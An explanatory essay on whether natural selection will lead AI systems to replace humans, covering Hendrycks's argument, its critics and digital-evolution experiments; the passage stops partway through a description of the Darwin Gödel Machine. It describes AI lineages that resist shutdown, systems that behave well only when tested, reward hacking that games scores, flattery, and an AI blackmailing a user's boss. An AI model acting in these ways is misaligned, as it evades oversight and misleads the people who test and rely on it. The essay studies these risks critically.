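# Natural selection and the replacement of humans by AI: the arguments and their critics

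## What natural selection is, and the two claims about AI replacing humans

Natural selection is change in a population that occurs because its members differ, pass on their differences, and leave unequal numbers of copies. Charles Darwin published the idea in 1859 to explain living things. Within four years a newspaper correspondent in New Zealand had applied it to machines, starting an argument that continues today over artificial intelligence. Some researchers hold that competition will select for AI systems that displace humanity, whether or not anyone intends it. Others, including the AI pioneer Richard Sutton and some effective accelerationists (members of a movement that began online in 2022 and favours the fastest possible growth of technology), hold that this displacement would be acceptable or good.

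The *prediction* is that selection pressures will lead AI systems to displace humans. The *endorsement* is that a world in which AI had displaced humans would be good, or at least acceptable. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other, and someone can accept either claim and reject the other, for example by expecting the displacement and dreading it.

### Lewontin's three conditions

The standard short statement of what selection requires comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, boiled Darwin's argument down to three conditions:

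- **Variation.** Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
- **Differential fitness.** The different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates in a given environment. (A variant's fitness is its expected success in leaving copies there.)
- **Heredity.** Fitness runs in families: the offspring of successful parents tend to be successful too.

A small example shows how much these can do. Suppose a million copies of a program run on a network, and a thousand of them carry a slight change. In each round an ordinary copy leaves 1 copy on average and a changed copy leaves 1.05. Write $p$ for the changed version's share of the population, and $w_A$ and $w_B$ for the average number of copies that the changed and ordinary versions leave. The share in the next round is

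$$p' = \frac{p\,w_A}{p\,w_A + (1-p)\,w_B}$$

which means that each round multiplies the odds, $p/(1-p)$, by $w_A/w_B = 1.05$. The odds start at 1 to 999. After 50 rounds the changed version is still only about 1 per cent of the population, and an observer could easily miss it. After 100 rounds it is about 12 per cent, after 150 about 60 per cent, and at round 236 it passes 99 per cent.

In this example, the number of ordinary copies stays at 999,000 while the changed version grows to about a hundred million by round 236. Selection does not require scarcity, as Lewontin pointed out. Two strains of bacteria in an excess of broth undergo selection if one divides faster. If the network had room for only a million copies in all, the shares would follow exactly the same path, but fewer than ten thousand ordinary copies would remain by round 236. Whether the ordinary version merely becomes insignificant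 or actually disappears depends on whether the two versions need the same limited resource.

The example also assumes that the 5 per cent advantage never changes, but in nature it often does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* describes populations in which each variant does better when it is rare. These populations settle into a stable mixture in which neither variant takes over. So showing that selection acts on a population is not enough to show that anything in it will be replaced.

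The three conditions don't require DNA. Lewontin asked only for a correlation between parent and offspring, and he said that cultural inheritance would do. His most striking example is a set of test-tube experiments by Sol Spiegelman and colleagues, who mixed RNA molecules with a copying enzyme and the raw materials for more RNA. Copying errors produced mutants, some of which were copied faster. With an inhibitor in the mixture, the original RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0. An hour of growth at those rates would multiply the ratio of mutant to original by about 40,000. Without the inhibitor, both doubled every minute and the mutant had no advantage. Selection therefore took place without any organisms, and the molecules' relative fitness depended on what else was in the tube.

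Philosophers call such a process substrate-neutral, meaning that it runs on any material that meets the conditions. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, accept that AI development can meet them in at least a minimal sense. Dan Hendrycks bases his argument that competition selects for selfish AI on these conditions.

### Selfish traits and the missing ladder

In this literature, a "selfish" trait is one that spreads its own lineage at others' expense. The word implies no motive or awareness. Lewontin discusses a clear example in house mice. Certain genes get into more than their expected share of a male's successful sperm, apparently because sperm without them survive less well. Mice that inherit two copies die or are sterile, but the genes still spread because their advantage among sperm offsets this harm. In a small population, they can replace all other versions and cause the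 population to die out. In the same sense, software that spread because users found it hard to uninstall would have a selfish trait, whatever its makers intended.

The mouse genes also count against a common picture of evolution as a ladder with intelligence near the top. In his 1893 Oxford lecture *Evolution and Ethics*, the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley blamed the phrase "survival of the fittest" for much of the confusion, since "fittest" sounds like "best". What is fittest depends on conditions. If the northern hemisphere cooled again, Huxley wrote, the fittest plants might be lichens and the microscopic organisms that turn snow red. In an 1890 letter quoted in Clark University's *Jungle versus Garden*, he wrote that natural selection "may work towards degradation", as it had in the epizoa, parasites that live on the bodies of other animals.

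Boudry and Friederich observe that many early forecasts of machine evolution, and some recent ones, relied on the idea that evolution drives life towards greater intelligence, which makes machines look like the obvious next step. Without that idea, anyone who predicts that AI will replace humans has to show that displacing humans, or some trait that leads to it, would help an AI system spread in its environment.

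A separate argument, instrumental convergence, doesn't depend on selection, so it would stand even if every evolutionary argument about AI failed. The argument is that agents with very different goals will all find survival and resources useful, because an agent that is switched off or has no resources can achieve little. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early version of it in 2008.

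### What "replacement" could mean

Humans are the dominant species on Earth. Boudry and Friederich note that humans and their livestock make up more than 96 per cent of the mass of all mammals, and that the fate of many wild species depends on what people decide. They cite what the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the gorilla problem: gorillas still exist, but their future depends on humans, a more intelligent relative, and the future of humans could come to depend on AI in the same way.

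Developers can copy a model exactly, combine it with another, or borrow a rival's method overnight, so the things that persist and compete are better thought of as lineages than as species: lines of systems that pass on weights (the learned numbers that fix a model's behaviour), code, training recipes or policies from one version to the next. "Replacement" can mean loss of control, in which people live on, perhaps comfortably, but no longer decide what happens; economic displacement, in which AI does the work and earns the income that gave people their bargaining power; or extinction. Each can happen without the others. A company that swaps its staff for software is evidence of economic displacement, but we can infer very little about extinction from it. Still, one kind of replacement might lead to another, because people whom nobody needs are in a weak position to defend their share of land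 and energy.

It is harder to say whether merging with machines would count as replacement. If people gradually added machine parts to their bodies and minds, or altered themselves until their descendants were no longer recognisably human, humanity would be gone in one sense, but nothing from outside would have taken its place. The answer depends on how much has to survive for the result to be "us".

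Post-humanism and transhumanism are also easily confused in discussions of merger. The post-humanism at issue in the endorsement is the view that AI may rightly take humanity's place. Transhumanism is the project of improving humans through technology such as life extension or mind uploading. Ferrando (2013), in *Posthumanism, Transhumanism, Antihumanism, Metahumanism, and New Materialisms*, calls it "ultra-humanism" because it carries on the Enlightenment's faith in reason and progress. Some transhumanists hope to become "posthuman", but they mean that people would change, in ways meant to benefit them.

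Academic posthumanism is a separate tradition that grew out of feminist literary criticism in the 1990s. It attacks the habit of ranking humans above everything else, and some humans above others. Ferrando rules out using this critique to support the endorsement, arguing that human primacy should not be replaced by another primacy, such as that of machines. Scholars in this tradition have tended to treat forecasts of machine succession as something to analyse. Katherine Hayles, for instance, studied the stories that artificial-life researchers tell about humans and their "silicon cousins".

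### Butler's letter, and Farmer and Belin's warning

The New Zealand correspondent was Samuel Butler, later the author of the novel *Erewhon*. His letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, appeared in The Press of Christchurch in June 1863 under the name Cellarius. It is partly a joke, with a passage on the courtship of steam engines, but the reasoning is careful. Butler traced machines from the lever to the steamship as if they were a new kingdom of life, and noted how much faster they had developed than animals or plants. He wrote that usefulness to humans plays the part among machines that natural selection plays in nature. This kind of selection is now called domestication, in which humans choose the criteria and control reproduction, as they do with cattle.

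Still, Butler concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors", and that man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". He guessed that the machines would treat us kindly for as long as they depended on us to feed them, repair them and build their young. That dependence would end once machines developed reproductive organs, and he thought people would help bring this about because it was in their own interest.

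Butler's own comparison with livestock exposes a weakness in his guess. Humans depend on livestock, yet he had to argue that the human practice of eating animals had, on balance, made the animals happier. Dependence gives the stronger party a reason to keep the weaker one in existence, but it needs some further reason to be kind, and Butler did not give one. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) start from his guess and build a formal model of when helpful AI survives selection.

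Butler closed by demanding "war to the death" against every machine. He added that if people said this was impossible, it only proved they were already enslaved. Irony aside, he was predicting that machines would replace humans, without endorsing it.

In *Artificial Life* (1991), the physicist J. Doyne Farmer and the lawyer Alletta Belin expected a new class of organisms to appear within fifty to a hundred years. Humans would design them at first, but they would be able to reproduce and evolve. The nearest existing example they gave was the computer virus, which copied itself and exploited its host much as a biological virus does, but still evolved mainly through the work of human programmers.

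Farmer and Belin thought the change would come in stages. At first people would modify the "genomes" of these artificial organisms for commercial purposes, in a symbiosis that benefited both species. As the organisms grew more intelligent, they could take control of their own genomes. Evolution would then speed up sharply, because improvements would be designed and passed directly to the next generation, whereas Darwinian evolution relies on lucky accidents. Farmer and Belin expected economic incentives to make all this unavoidable, whether or not scientists chose to study it. They feared military use most, because once self-reproducing weapons existed, an agreement to dismantle them might be impossible to carry out.

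Much of this anticipates the current debate, including the idea that commercial pressure is enough and nobody has to want the result. But at the end of the essay, within a page or so, Farmer and Belin moved from what evolution does to what attitude people ought to take towards it. They wrote that no species lasts forever and that there is no reason to think humans are exempt. Humanity's successors, they suggested, might be "glorious, enlightened creatures", and to shun artificial life without deeper thought would show "a shallow anthropocentrism". They hedged this heavily, and said the successors might equally turn out cold and malevolent.

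### From "is" to "ought"

The philosopher David Hume complained about that kind of move in the *Treatise of Human Nature*. He observed that writers on morality reason for a while about what is and is not the case, and then suddenly every sentence contains an "ought". The "ought" expresses a new relation, so it needs a reason of its own, which the writers seldom give. Millgram (1997), in *Hume on Practical Reasoning*, notes that scholars dispute how to read the passage, but the claim philosophers now call Hume's Law is that "is" does not entail "ought".

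The conclusion of the argument "AI will outcompete us, so we should let it take over" does not follow without an added premise, such as "whatever wins a competition deserves to" or "the more intelligence there is, the better, whoever has it". Evidence that AI will outcompete us does not support such a premise. If replacement were certain, there might be no point in resisting it, but that would not make it good. Most people are certain that they will die and do not conclude that their death is a good thing. There may still be good arguments for letting AI take over, but they have to address questions of value, such as what the successors would be like, whether they would have experiences, and what would be lost.

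Huxley applied the same thought directly to evolution. His main opponent was Herbert Spencer, who thought governments should leave competition among people as free from interference as it is among animals. A century later, Farmer and Belin took their broad notion of evolution from Spencer. Huxley was willing to believe that evolution had produced our moral feelings, but it had also produced the immoral ones, so he didn't think a feeling was good just because it had evolved: "The thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist." He thought moral progress meant combating what he called the cosmic process, so that as many people as possible become fit to survive. Clark University also quotes a letter from 1860 in which he took a different view, calling the justice of the natural order as clear to him as any scientific fact.

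Some of Huxley's critics objected that human morality is a product of the cosmic process, so it cannot oppose that process. He replied in a letter of October 1893 that they might as well say that artifice does not oppose nature, because it is part of nature in the broadest sense. The reply seems right, since gardeners pull up weeds even though both are products of evolution. But it does not show that morality will succeed against the cosmic process, and Huxley claimed only a well-founded hope of "a certain measure of success".

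## Hendrycks's argument that competition selects for selfish AI

Farmer and Belin expected commerce to push machine evolution out of human hands, but they left open whether humanity's successors would be enlightened or malevolent. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, thinks the answer is fairly predictable. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that the most successful AI systems will probably be selfish, whatever their makers want. The argument runs as follows:

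1. AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, so natural selection will act on AI systems.
2. Competition among companies and among militaries weakens human choice over which systems spread.
3. Natural selection tends to favour selfish traits, and the circumstances that produce altruism in nature will not hold between AI and humans.
4. Therefore the most influential AI systems will tend to automate human roles, deceive people and gain power. If they are also more intelligent than humans, humanity could lose control of its future.

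In older accounts of AI risk, a flaw in training typically leaves one very powerful system with the wrong goal. In Hendrycks's account, many systems compete, and they can cause harm without any of them intending it. It also doesn't help much if one company builds a safe system, since a less scrupulous competitor can take its place in the market.

### How competition is supposed to do it

Hendrycks argues that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions. Systems vary because companies, armies and individual users want different things and adapt their models accordingly. Some systems spread further than others. Each generation also resembles the one before, since even developers who train a model from scratch reuse earlier architectures and data. He compares this to web browsers. Internet Explorer died out despite Microsoft's monopoly, and its replacement, Edge, runs on the same underlying technology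 as Google's Chrome, so the winning design spread even into a rival's product. AI generations could also be very short. In the lecture slides *Introduction to ML Safety*, Hendrycks (2024) imagines new versions appearing second by second.

For a formal basis he cites the Price equation, a general formula for how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next:

$$\bar w\,\Delta \bar z = \mathrm{Cov}(w,z) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)$$

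Here $z$ is how much of the trait a system has, $w$ is the number of successors it leaves, and bars mark averages. The covariance is positive when systems with more of the trait leave more successors. The last term covers differences between a system and its successors, such as those caused by a developer's fixes. The equation applies to software as well as to organisms, but it does not determine whether the covariance for a given trait, such as deceptiveness, is positive or negative.

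Competition shapes AI through the choices of the people who deploy it. One company might tell its AI agents "don't break the law", while a less careful company tells its agents "don't get caught breaking the law". The second company's agents can do everything the first's can and can also profit from breaking the law, so they will tend to do better, and rivals will feel pressure to copy them. Competition also weakens oversight, because a company that has checked its AI's work for a year and found nothing wrong will be tempted to stop checking. Military leaders may likewise accept what they believe is a 10 per cent chance of losing control of AI weapons if they think they are certain to lose a war without them.

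Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that competition already erodes safety. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that its engineers could inspect. Later deep-learning systems learn for themselves, and their makers understand them much less well. This is evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance, but it is weaker evidence that they would put up with systems that work against them, because opacity doesn't harm a buyer until something goes wrong.

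Hendrycks expects some traits to spread that no buyer would ask for. If one AI system is easy to switch off and another is so entangled in a company's daily operations that switching it off would be expensive, the company is more likely to switch off the first. Over time the entangled kind accumulates, whether or not the systems want to survive.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates Hendrycks's argument, calls any trait selfish if it expands AIs' influence at the expense of humans. One of its examples is an AI system that helps people build more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to interpret. By Hendrycks's standard, software that does a job well enough to put someone out of work can be selfish too. This broad definition makes it easier to show that selfish traits will spread, but harder to conclude that AI will seize power, because many of these traits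 involve neither deception nor the pursuit of power. Hendrycks notes in an appendix that a selfish lineage can even gain by giving up power, as elephants do when they evolve to be smaller in places without predators. To get from selfishness to power-seeking, he also has to argue that an agent with more influence and resources serves its owner's goals better, so more people adopt it.

### Why natural altruism would not protect humans

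Hendrycks accepts that evolution produces altruism. Vampire bats, for example, regurgitate blood for group members that have failed to feed, and worker ants tend the colony's larvae without ever having young of their own. But he argues that the mechanisms behind this altruism would not make AIs altruistic toward humans.

Kin selection works because relatives carry many of the same genes. Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, is that a gene for helping can spread when

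$$r\,b > c$$

where $c$ is the cost to the helper, $b$ is the benefit to the recipient, and $r$ is their relatedness. For full siblings $r$ is one half, so the benefit has to be more than twice the cost. Between an AI system and a human $r$ is roughly zero, and no benefit is large enough. (Hendrycks's own sentence on this has the inequality the wrong way round, but the conclusion he draws is correct.) Copies of the same AI system, on the other hand, would be as closely related as it is possible to be, so kin selection would tend to make them favour one another. Humans are more closely related to cows than to any AI, he points out, and we would not want AI to treat us as we treat cows.

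Reciprocity fails for a different reason. Helping someone who may return the favour, or helping to earn a good reputation, benefits the helper only while the other party has something to offer. People, for example, cooperate with each other but rarely with ravens. Once AI systems are far more capable than any human, they may gain plenty by cooperating among themselves and next to nothing by cooperating with humans. Butler's guess that machines would be kind for as long as they needed people has the same weakness. Competition between groups would not favour cooperation with humans either, since groups made up only of AI systems would outcompete mixed groups unless the humans in them contributed something.

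Hendrycks also considers whether more intelligent systems would be more moral. He argues that this would protect humans only if there are moral truths that reason can discover, those truths are good for humans, and AI systems act on them. He thinks it would be foolish to bet on all of these conditions holding.

These arguments explain why altruism would be unlikely to arise in AI by itself. But when people control the breeding, helpfulness towards humans doesn't need kin selection or reciprocity to sustain it. A guide dog, for example, leads a blind stranger across the road without being related to them or keeping track of favours, because people selected its ancestors for that temperament and then trained it.

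### The remedies he proposes

Hendrycks doesn't think an AI takeover is inevitable, and he strongly disagrees with people who would welcome one. He thinks they confuse evolution with progress. About a third of *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* is about ways to resist selection for selfish AI. Developers could train systems on objectives that balance several moral outlooks, add an "artificial conscience" that vetoes harmful actions, and build tools to inspect a neural network's inner workings. Cooperative AI systems could form a "Leviathan", a coalition against any system that tries to dominate. Hendrycks finds a weakness in each of these measures and hopes that several together will catch what each one misses.

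He also wants governments to regulate AI as they regulate aviation. His closing advice is to support safety research, withhold rights from AI systems for the next several decades, and cooperate internationally to "extinguish competitive pressures". The advice on rights follows from the evolutionary argument, because a right not to be switched off would take away one of the main ways of selecting against dangerous systems. Ending the competition would do the most, since it would remove one of the argument's premises, but it is also the hardest to achieve, for the reasons the argument gives.

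### Boudry and Friederich's reply

In a 2025 reply in *Philosophical Studies*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of "natural selection". They say he uses a minimal sense, which also covers dog breeding, to show that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but then relies on the record of blind selection, in which nobody chooses and whatever copies itself best spreads, to infer that the winners will be selfish.

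To show how far apart these are, they borrow the idea of a "Darwinian space" from Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher of biology. Each dimension of the space is a respect in which populations can be more or less Darwinian. Most animals are clear cases. Human empires are more marginal, because they grow and compete but do not reproduce in any definite sense.

One dimension is copying fidelity. Selection needs copying that is accurate enough for good variants to persist but imperfect enough for new ones to keep arising. The machinery that copies DNA makes about one error in 100,000 letters, and proofreading and repair bring the final rate in animal and plant cells down to one in ten billion or less. Computers can copy a model's weights exactly, so new variants of AI have to come mainly from sources other than copying errors. At present, engineers and the training runs they set up supply nearly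 all of them. Boudry and Friederich complain that Hendrycks does not say whether the variation he has in mind comes from copying errors or from deliberate changes by designers.

Inheritance can also be vertical, from parent to offspring, or horizontal, between contemporaries. Animals inherit almost everything vertically, so their lineages stay separate. AI developers constantly borrow methods from rivals, and some companies release their models for anyone to build on. Boudry and Friederich think that selection is weaker when lineages mix like this, but I don't find that very reassuring. Bacteria, their own example, swap genes across lineages, which is one way antibiotic resistance spreads. A harmful trait bundled with a useful method could spread through the AI industry in the same way.

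Evolution in nature mostly proceeds by small changes, each of which has to survive before the next can build on it. AI developers can also throw out a design and start again, which leaves less opportunity for a complicated adaptation, such as an animal's fear of death, to develop gradually.

Boudry and Friederich put most weight on direction by intelligent designers. Direction affects which traits selection produces, while copying fidelity, borrowing and step size affect how efficiently selection works. Designers can direct variation, by introducing changes they expect to work, and selection, by deciding which results to keep. Directing selection has the greater effect, since even random changes will lead to docile animals if a breeder keeps only the docile ones. AI development is highly directed in both ways.

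Dog breeding meets all of Lewontin's conditions, because dogs vary in temperament, their pups inherit it, and some dogs leave more pups than others. Yet many breeds have become meek and obedient, because people kill dogs that attack humans or prevent them from breeding. Breeders have also produced fighting dogs, and Boudry and Friederich stress that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". An army that developed AI to be as lethal as possible would be domesticating it in their sense.

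A cocker spaniel's genes could be called selfish, since floppy ears induce people to breed more spaniels. Boudry and Friederich consider this description misleading, though not strictly wrong. If a selfish trait is just one that helps its lineage spread, then selection obviously favours selfish traits, but they can be as harmless as floppy ears. Hendrycks's premise is alarming only if selfish traits also harm people, and dog breeding shows that selection need not favour harmful traits.

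### Whether the breeders are really in charge

Hendrycks anticipates the objection in his appendix. He argues that people who choose among AI systems mostly choose whatever keeps them competitive, so nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural selection. He sees little use in distinguishing artificial from natural selection, and quotes Godfrey-Smith's remark that the distinction has no theoretical importance within biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that selection occurs either way. But Hendrycks is trying to predict which traits selection will favor, and the distinction is crucial to that prediction.

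I think Boudry and Friederich are right about this, but the point about competition still holds. A breeder who would go bankrupt without selling vicious dogs has little choice about what to breed. So what customers and governments reward matters a great deal, and Boudry and Friederich look to other dangerous technologies for evidence.

Airlines compete fiercely, and flying has become much safer. Passengers want safety, regulators insist on it, and an airline that neglects it can go out of business, as Pan Am did after the 1988 Lockerbie bombing revealed failures in its security. Hendrycks cites a 95 per cent fall in US commercial aviation deaths over twenty years as an argument for regulation. Nuclear power became one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy, even counting the accidents, although early critics predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would erode safety standards.

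These cases refute the idea that competition always makes a technology more dangerous, but they are weaker evidence about AI. A plane crash is public and kills the airline's own customers, whereas the harm from an AI system may be hard to notice or may fall on people who never bought it. The nuclear case also partly supports Hendrycks, because Boudry and Friederich mention analysts who think safety rules became strict enough to hamper the industry's growth. Governments accepted slower growth for nuclear power, but they might not accept it for AI if they thought a rival was about to pull ahead.

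Boudry and Friederich acknowledge two further differences between nuclear power and AI. Nuclear regulators can concentrate on known failures such as loss of coolant, while general-purpose AI can go wrong in more ways than anyone can list in advance. Engineers also understand reactors far better than they understand neural networks. Boudry and Friederich answer that neither difference creates pressure towards selfishness in particular. Breeders worked for centuries without knowing how inheritance worked. This led to accidents, such as potatoes that turned poisonous, but it did not make their selection blind.

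Unlike a dog, though, an AI system might work out its breeder's criteria, then behave well during testing and differently afterwards. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system with a selfish motive to hide must already be selfish, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. That reply works against a story about scheming AI, but Hendrycks also gives an example of a product with no motives. Volkswagen installed software that reduced its cars' emissions only during official tests. Buyers who can see little besides test results will select products that pass the tests, even by methods the buyers would reject if they knew about them. A hidden fault would still need to bring some advantage to become more common, such as making a product cheaper or its results look better.

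Hendrycks and his critics Boudry and Friederich largely agree about feral AI. If AI systems began copying themselves without human supervision, as computer viruses do, and competed for computing time and money, Boudry and Friederich say the result would be "highly undesirable for all the reasons that Hendrycks outlines". After many generations, they would expect the systems to strive for dominance and resist any attempt to switch them off. They cannot rule out that such a contest might start by accident or that somebody might set one up deliberately. A 2026 exchange in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* dealt with how close feral AI is, and Boudry discusses it in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026).

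They also suggest that very intelligent systems would plan their own evolution instead of relying on blind trial and error. But planners would still compete with each other. Hendrycks expects that among systems that can edit their own values, those whose only goal is to spread will outcompete the rest, which he calls fitness convergence. Even if he is wrong, AI systems that choose their own selection criteria are no longer under human control.

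### What selection acts on in machine learning

In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), the engineer Eric Drexler, best known for his early work on nanotechnology, makes a more technical objection. He points out that biological selection acts on whole organisms, which live and reproduce or don't, while selection in machine learning acts on weights, architectures, training procedures and data. A training program measures the model's error on a task, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats. Nothing in this procedure rewards a system for continuing to exist. A failed organism contributes nothing further, but even a useless intermediate state of a model provides information about how to adjust the weights next.

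Drexler concludes that AI systems don't develop a survival drive by default. They can imitate one, because they learn from text written by people who want to live. He concedes in a footnote that reinforcement learning, some design choices and economic pressure can produce self-preserving behaviour, but he regards these as avoidable risks. Like Boudry and Friederich, he compares AI systems to domestic animals, and he emphasises the danger that they will evolve to please people. Social media feeds have already done a good deal of harm by giving people what they appear to want.

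Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, also argues that genes for a deceptive wing pattern spread in moths because the deception works, whereas a deployed language model's propagation doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. This seems right for a single running copy but doubtful for a lineage. If customers prefer a model that flatters them, its maker earns more and has a reason to train the next version to do the same. Hendrycks's argument doesn't require AI systems to want anything, and his list of traits likely to spread includes merely appearing useful, which is close to Drexler's worry.

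In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen argues that living things have preferences because they must keep rebuilding themselves or die. Natural selection has given them internal substitutes for selection, such as the distaste that makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry before it can do harm. An AI system does nothing to maintain itself and relies on a data centre's staff to keep its power on. People select AI for usefulness, so Heylighen expects it to be submissive or sycophantic, "the opposite of selfish, dominant, or competitive". He therefore sees no need to worry about AI wanting to enslave or exterminate anyone.

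Heylighen's account gives a good reason to doubt that AI has an animal's drive for dominance, but a system can do harm without one. Heylighen himself describes an AI that, while trying to save a user's job, looks for material to blackmail the user's boss. He trusts developers to train models not to do this, but Hendrycks worries that developers who make that effort will fall behind their competitors.

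### The direction of selection

Hendrycks writes that, because selection is assured once the basic conditions hold, "this leaves only a question of evolutionary pressure's intensity". I think this is his main mistake, because selection also has a direction. If customers and regulators reject systems that deceive them, fiercer competition will get rid of deceptive systems faster. So his premise about selfish traits fails, at least as a general claim about AI. But harmful traits will spread if the people choosing AI systems reward them or can't detect them, or if people lose control of the copying. Whether competition will bring this about is an empirical question, and Hendrycks supports his answer mostly with scenarios and the history of deep learning.

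The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), asked for a model. Even a toy model helps show what Hendrycks could say in reply. Suppose that half of all AI systems are hard to switch off, and that these leave 1.2 successors each on average while the others leave 0.8. Selection alone would raise the share of hard-to-stop systems from 50 to 60 per cent in one generation. If developers find and remove the trait in a quarter of the successors that would have inherited it, the share falls to 45 per cent instead. In the Price equation, selection (the covariance term) adds 10 percentage points and the developers' repairs subtract 15.

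If these rates persisted, the share would keep falling but would level off at 25 per cent. To eliminate the trait, developers would have to remove it from at least a third of the successors in every generation. Domestication can therefore work without being perfect, provided that developers remove the trait often enough to offset its advantage. Hendrycks can argue that they won't, because they can't remove traits they haven't found and a race to release new models leaves them less time to look. That would be a good argument if he could show how far the repair rate is likely to fall. Boudry and Friederich would need to show that the rate is high enough now, or that buyers dislike such traits enough to eliminate their advantage.

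## Evolution inside computers: what the experiments produced

Hendrycks and his critics mostly use examples such as dogs, airlines and web browsers. Researchers have also been running evolution inside computers since about 1990, and their results are more direct evidence of whether selfish traits can appear without anyone wanting them.

### Tierra

In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), the biologist Thomas Ray described Tierra, a system with room for 60,000 instructions. He started it with a single program of 80 instructions that did nothing except copy itself. The program found the markers at its beginning and end, subtracted their addresses to get its length, reserved a block of memory that long, copied itself there one instruction at a time, and released the copy as an independent program.

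Tierra mutated programs by flipping one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, and it also flipped bits anywhere in memory at a lower rate. Each program got a slice of processor time in turn. Once memory was 80 per cent full, a routine called the reaper began deleting programs from the top of a queue. New programs joined at the bottom, and those that made errors moved up faster, so old and faulty programs tended to be deleted first. Nobody scored the programs or chose which ones to keep.

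One possible mutation flipped a single bit, which changed a marker in the middle of the ancestor to match the end marker. A program with this error measured itself as 45 instructions long, so it copied only that much and left out the copying routine. Its offspring could not reproduce alone, but Tierra protected a program's memory only from being overwritten, so they could reproduce by running a neighbour's copying routine. When the settings favoured small programs, this selfish trait gave them an advantage over their hosts, although they were far too simple to have motives.

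An arms race followed. Hosts of 79 instructions evolved that resisted the parasites, and then parasites of 51 instructions evolved that got around the resistance. Hyper-parasites evolved next. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine replaced the parasite's record of its own location and length with the hyper-parasite's, so the parasite's processor time then went into copying the hyper-parasite. This drove the parasites extinct and left a population of close relatives. Programs of 61 instructions then evolved that could reproduce only beside others of their kind. Ray thought the population's relatedness helped them evolve, as Hamilton's rule would suggest. Finally, cheaters of 27 instructions settled between these cooperators and captured control of execution as it passed from one to the other.

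The cheaters were a third of the ancestor's length, which is another reason to doubt that evolution always progresses toward greater complexity. When Ray changed the settings so that size made no difference, populations stayed near 80 instructions for a long time and then jumped to between 400 and 800. Ray didn't select the programs himself, but his rules for sharing processor time strongly influenced which kinds succeeded.

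Exploitation did not always end in replacement, either. The ancestor and the 45-instruction parasite coexisted indefinitely, because whenever hosts became scarce, the parasites couldn't find a copying routine and made errors, and the reaper removed them. In another test, Ray switched off mutation and put 20 sizes of host together. Only 8 sizes remained after 30 million instructions. When he added the parasite, 15 host sizes remained after 35 million. The hyper-parasites, however, could reproduce without their victims, which fits Butler's worry that machines would stop needing people once they could reproduce by themselves.

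Ray ran Tierra on a simulated computer, partly because he feared that programs evolving in real machine code could become viruses that were hard to eradicate. He also quoted the theorist Cariani's remark that devices that set their own criteria would not be useful for our purposes, since their criteria might diverge from ours. This gives commercial developers a reason not to deliberately build anything like Tierra.

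### Organisms that behaved differently when tested

Avida, which Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created in 1993, gives researchers more control. Its organisms also copy themselves, but they get extra processor time for performing tasks such as adding two numbers, which lets them replicate faster (Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues, *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, 2013).

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of anecdotes by Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), describes an experiment by Ofria. He wanted to study how organisms cope with high mutation rates while keeping them from getting faster at copying themselves, which would complicate the study. He had the system pause at every mutation, measure the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test environment, and delete the mutant if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates held steady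 for a while and then began to rise again.

The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received them. Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal ones. This helped, but organisms now performed the speed-enhancing tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test, and if it passed, it could then still copy itself faster. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each lineage in real time and removing any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

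Boudry and Friederich argued that a system with a selfish motive to hide must already be selfish. Ofria's organisms had no motives, and their concealment came from selection. The test deleted mutants that copied fast during it, so the fast copiers that remained were those that copied slowly when tested. This was possible because fast copying was an advantage outside the test and the inputs differed during the test. An AI developer could create the same conditions by screening out flattery before release and then earning more from models that flatter, if a model could behave differently in screening and in ordinary use.

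The second round of Ofria's experiment is a warning even for developers whose tests look exactly like normal use. A model that misbehaves in one conversation in twenty has about a 60 per cent chance of passing ten independent trials. A hundred trials would catch it more than 99 per cent of the time, but a model that misbehaves once in a thousand conversations would still pass about 90 per cent of the time. Monitoring after release, the closest equivalent to Ofria's final fix, can catch misbehaviour that the tests miss.

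Other cases in the collection involve a fitness function, a score the experimenter uses to decide what reproduces. A program-repair system called GenProg had to fix a faulty sorting program, and its score depended on whether the output was in order. It produced a program that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, an evolved program deleted the files that held the correct answers, after which it and all its competitors got perfect scores. The experimenters were choosing what to reproduce, as breeders do when they domesticate animals, and still got results they didn't want. Lehman and colleagues chose the most surprising stories from 90 submissions, so the collection doesn't show how often this happens, though they think misjudged scores are probably the most common source of surprise in the field.

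### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A more recent system applies the same idea to programs that write software. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, began with one coding agent, meaning a language model together with the code that gives it tools and instructions. The model's weights never changed. Only the surrounding code evolved, in a loop:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
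2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes an improvement and writes it into a copy of its own code.
3. The new agent attempts a set of programming problems.
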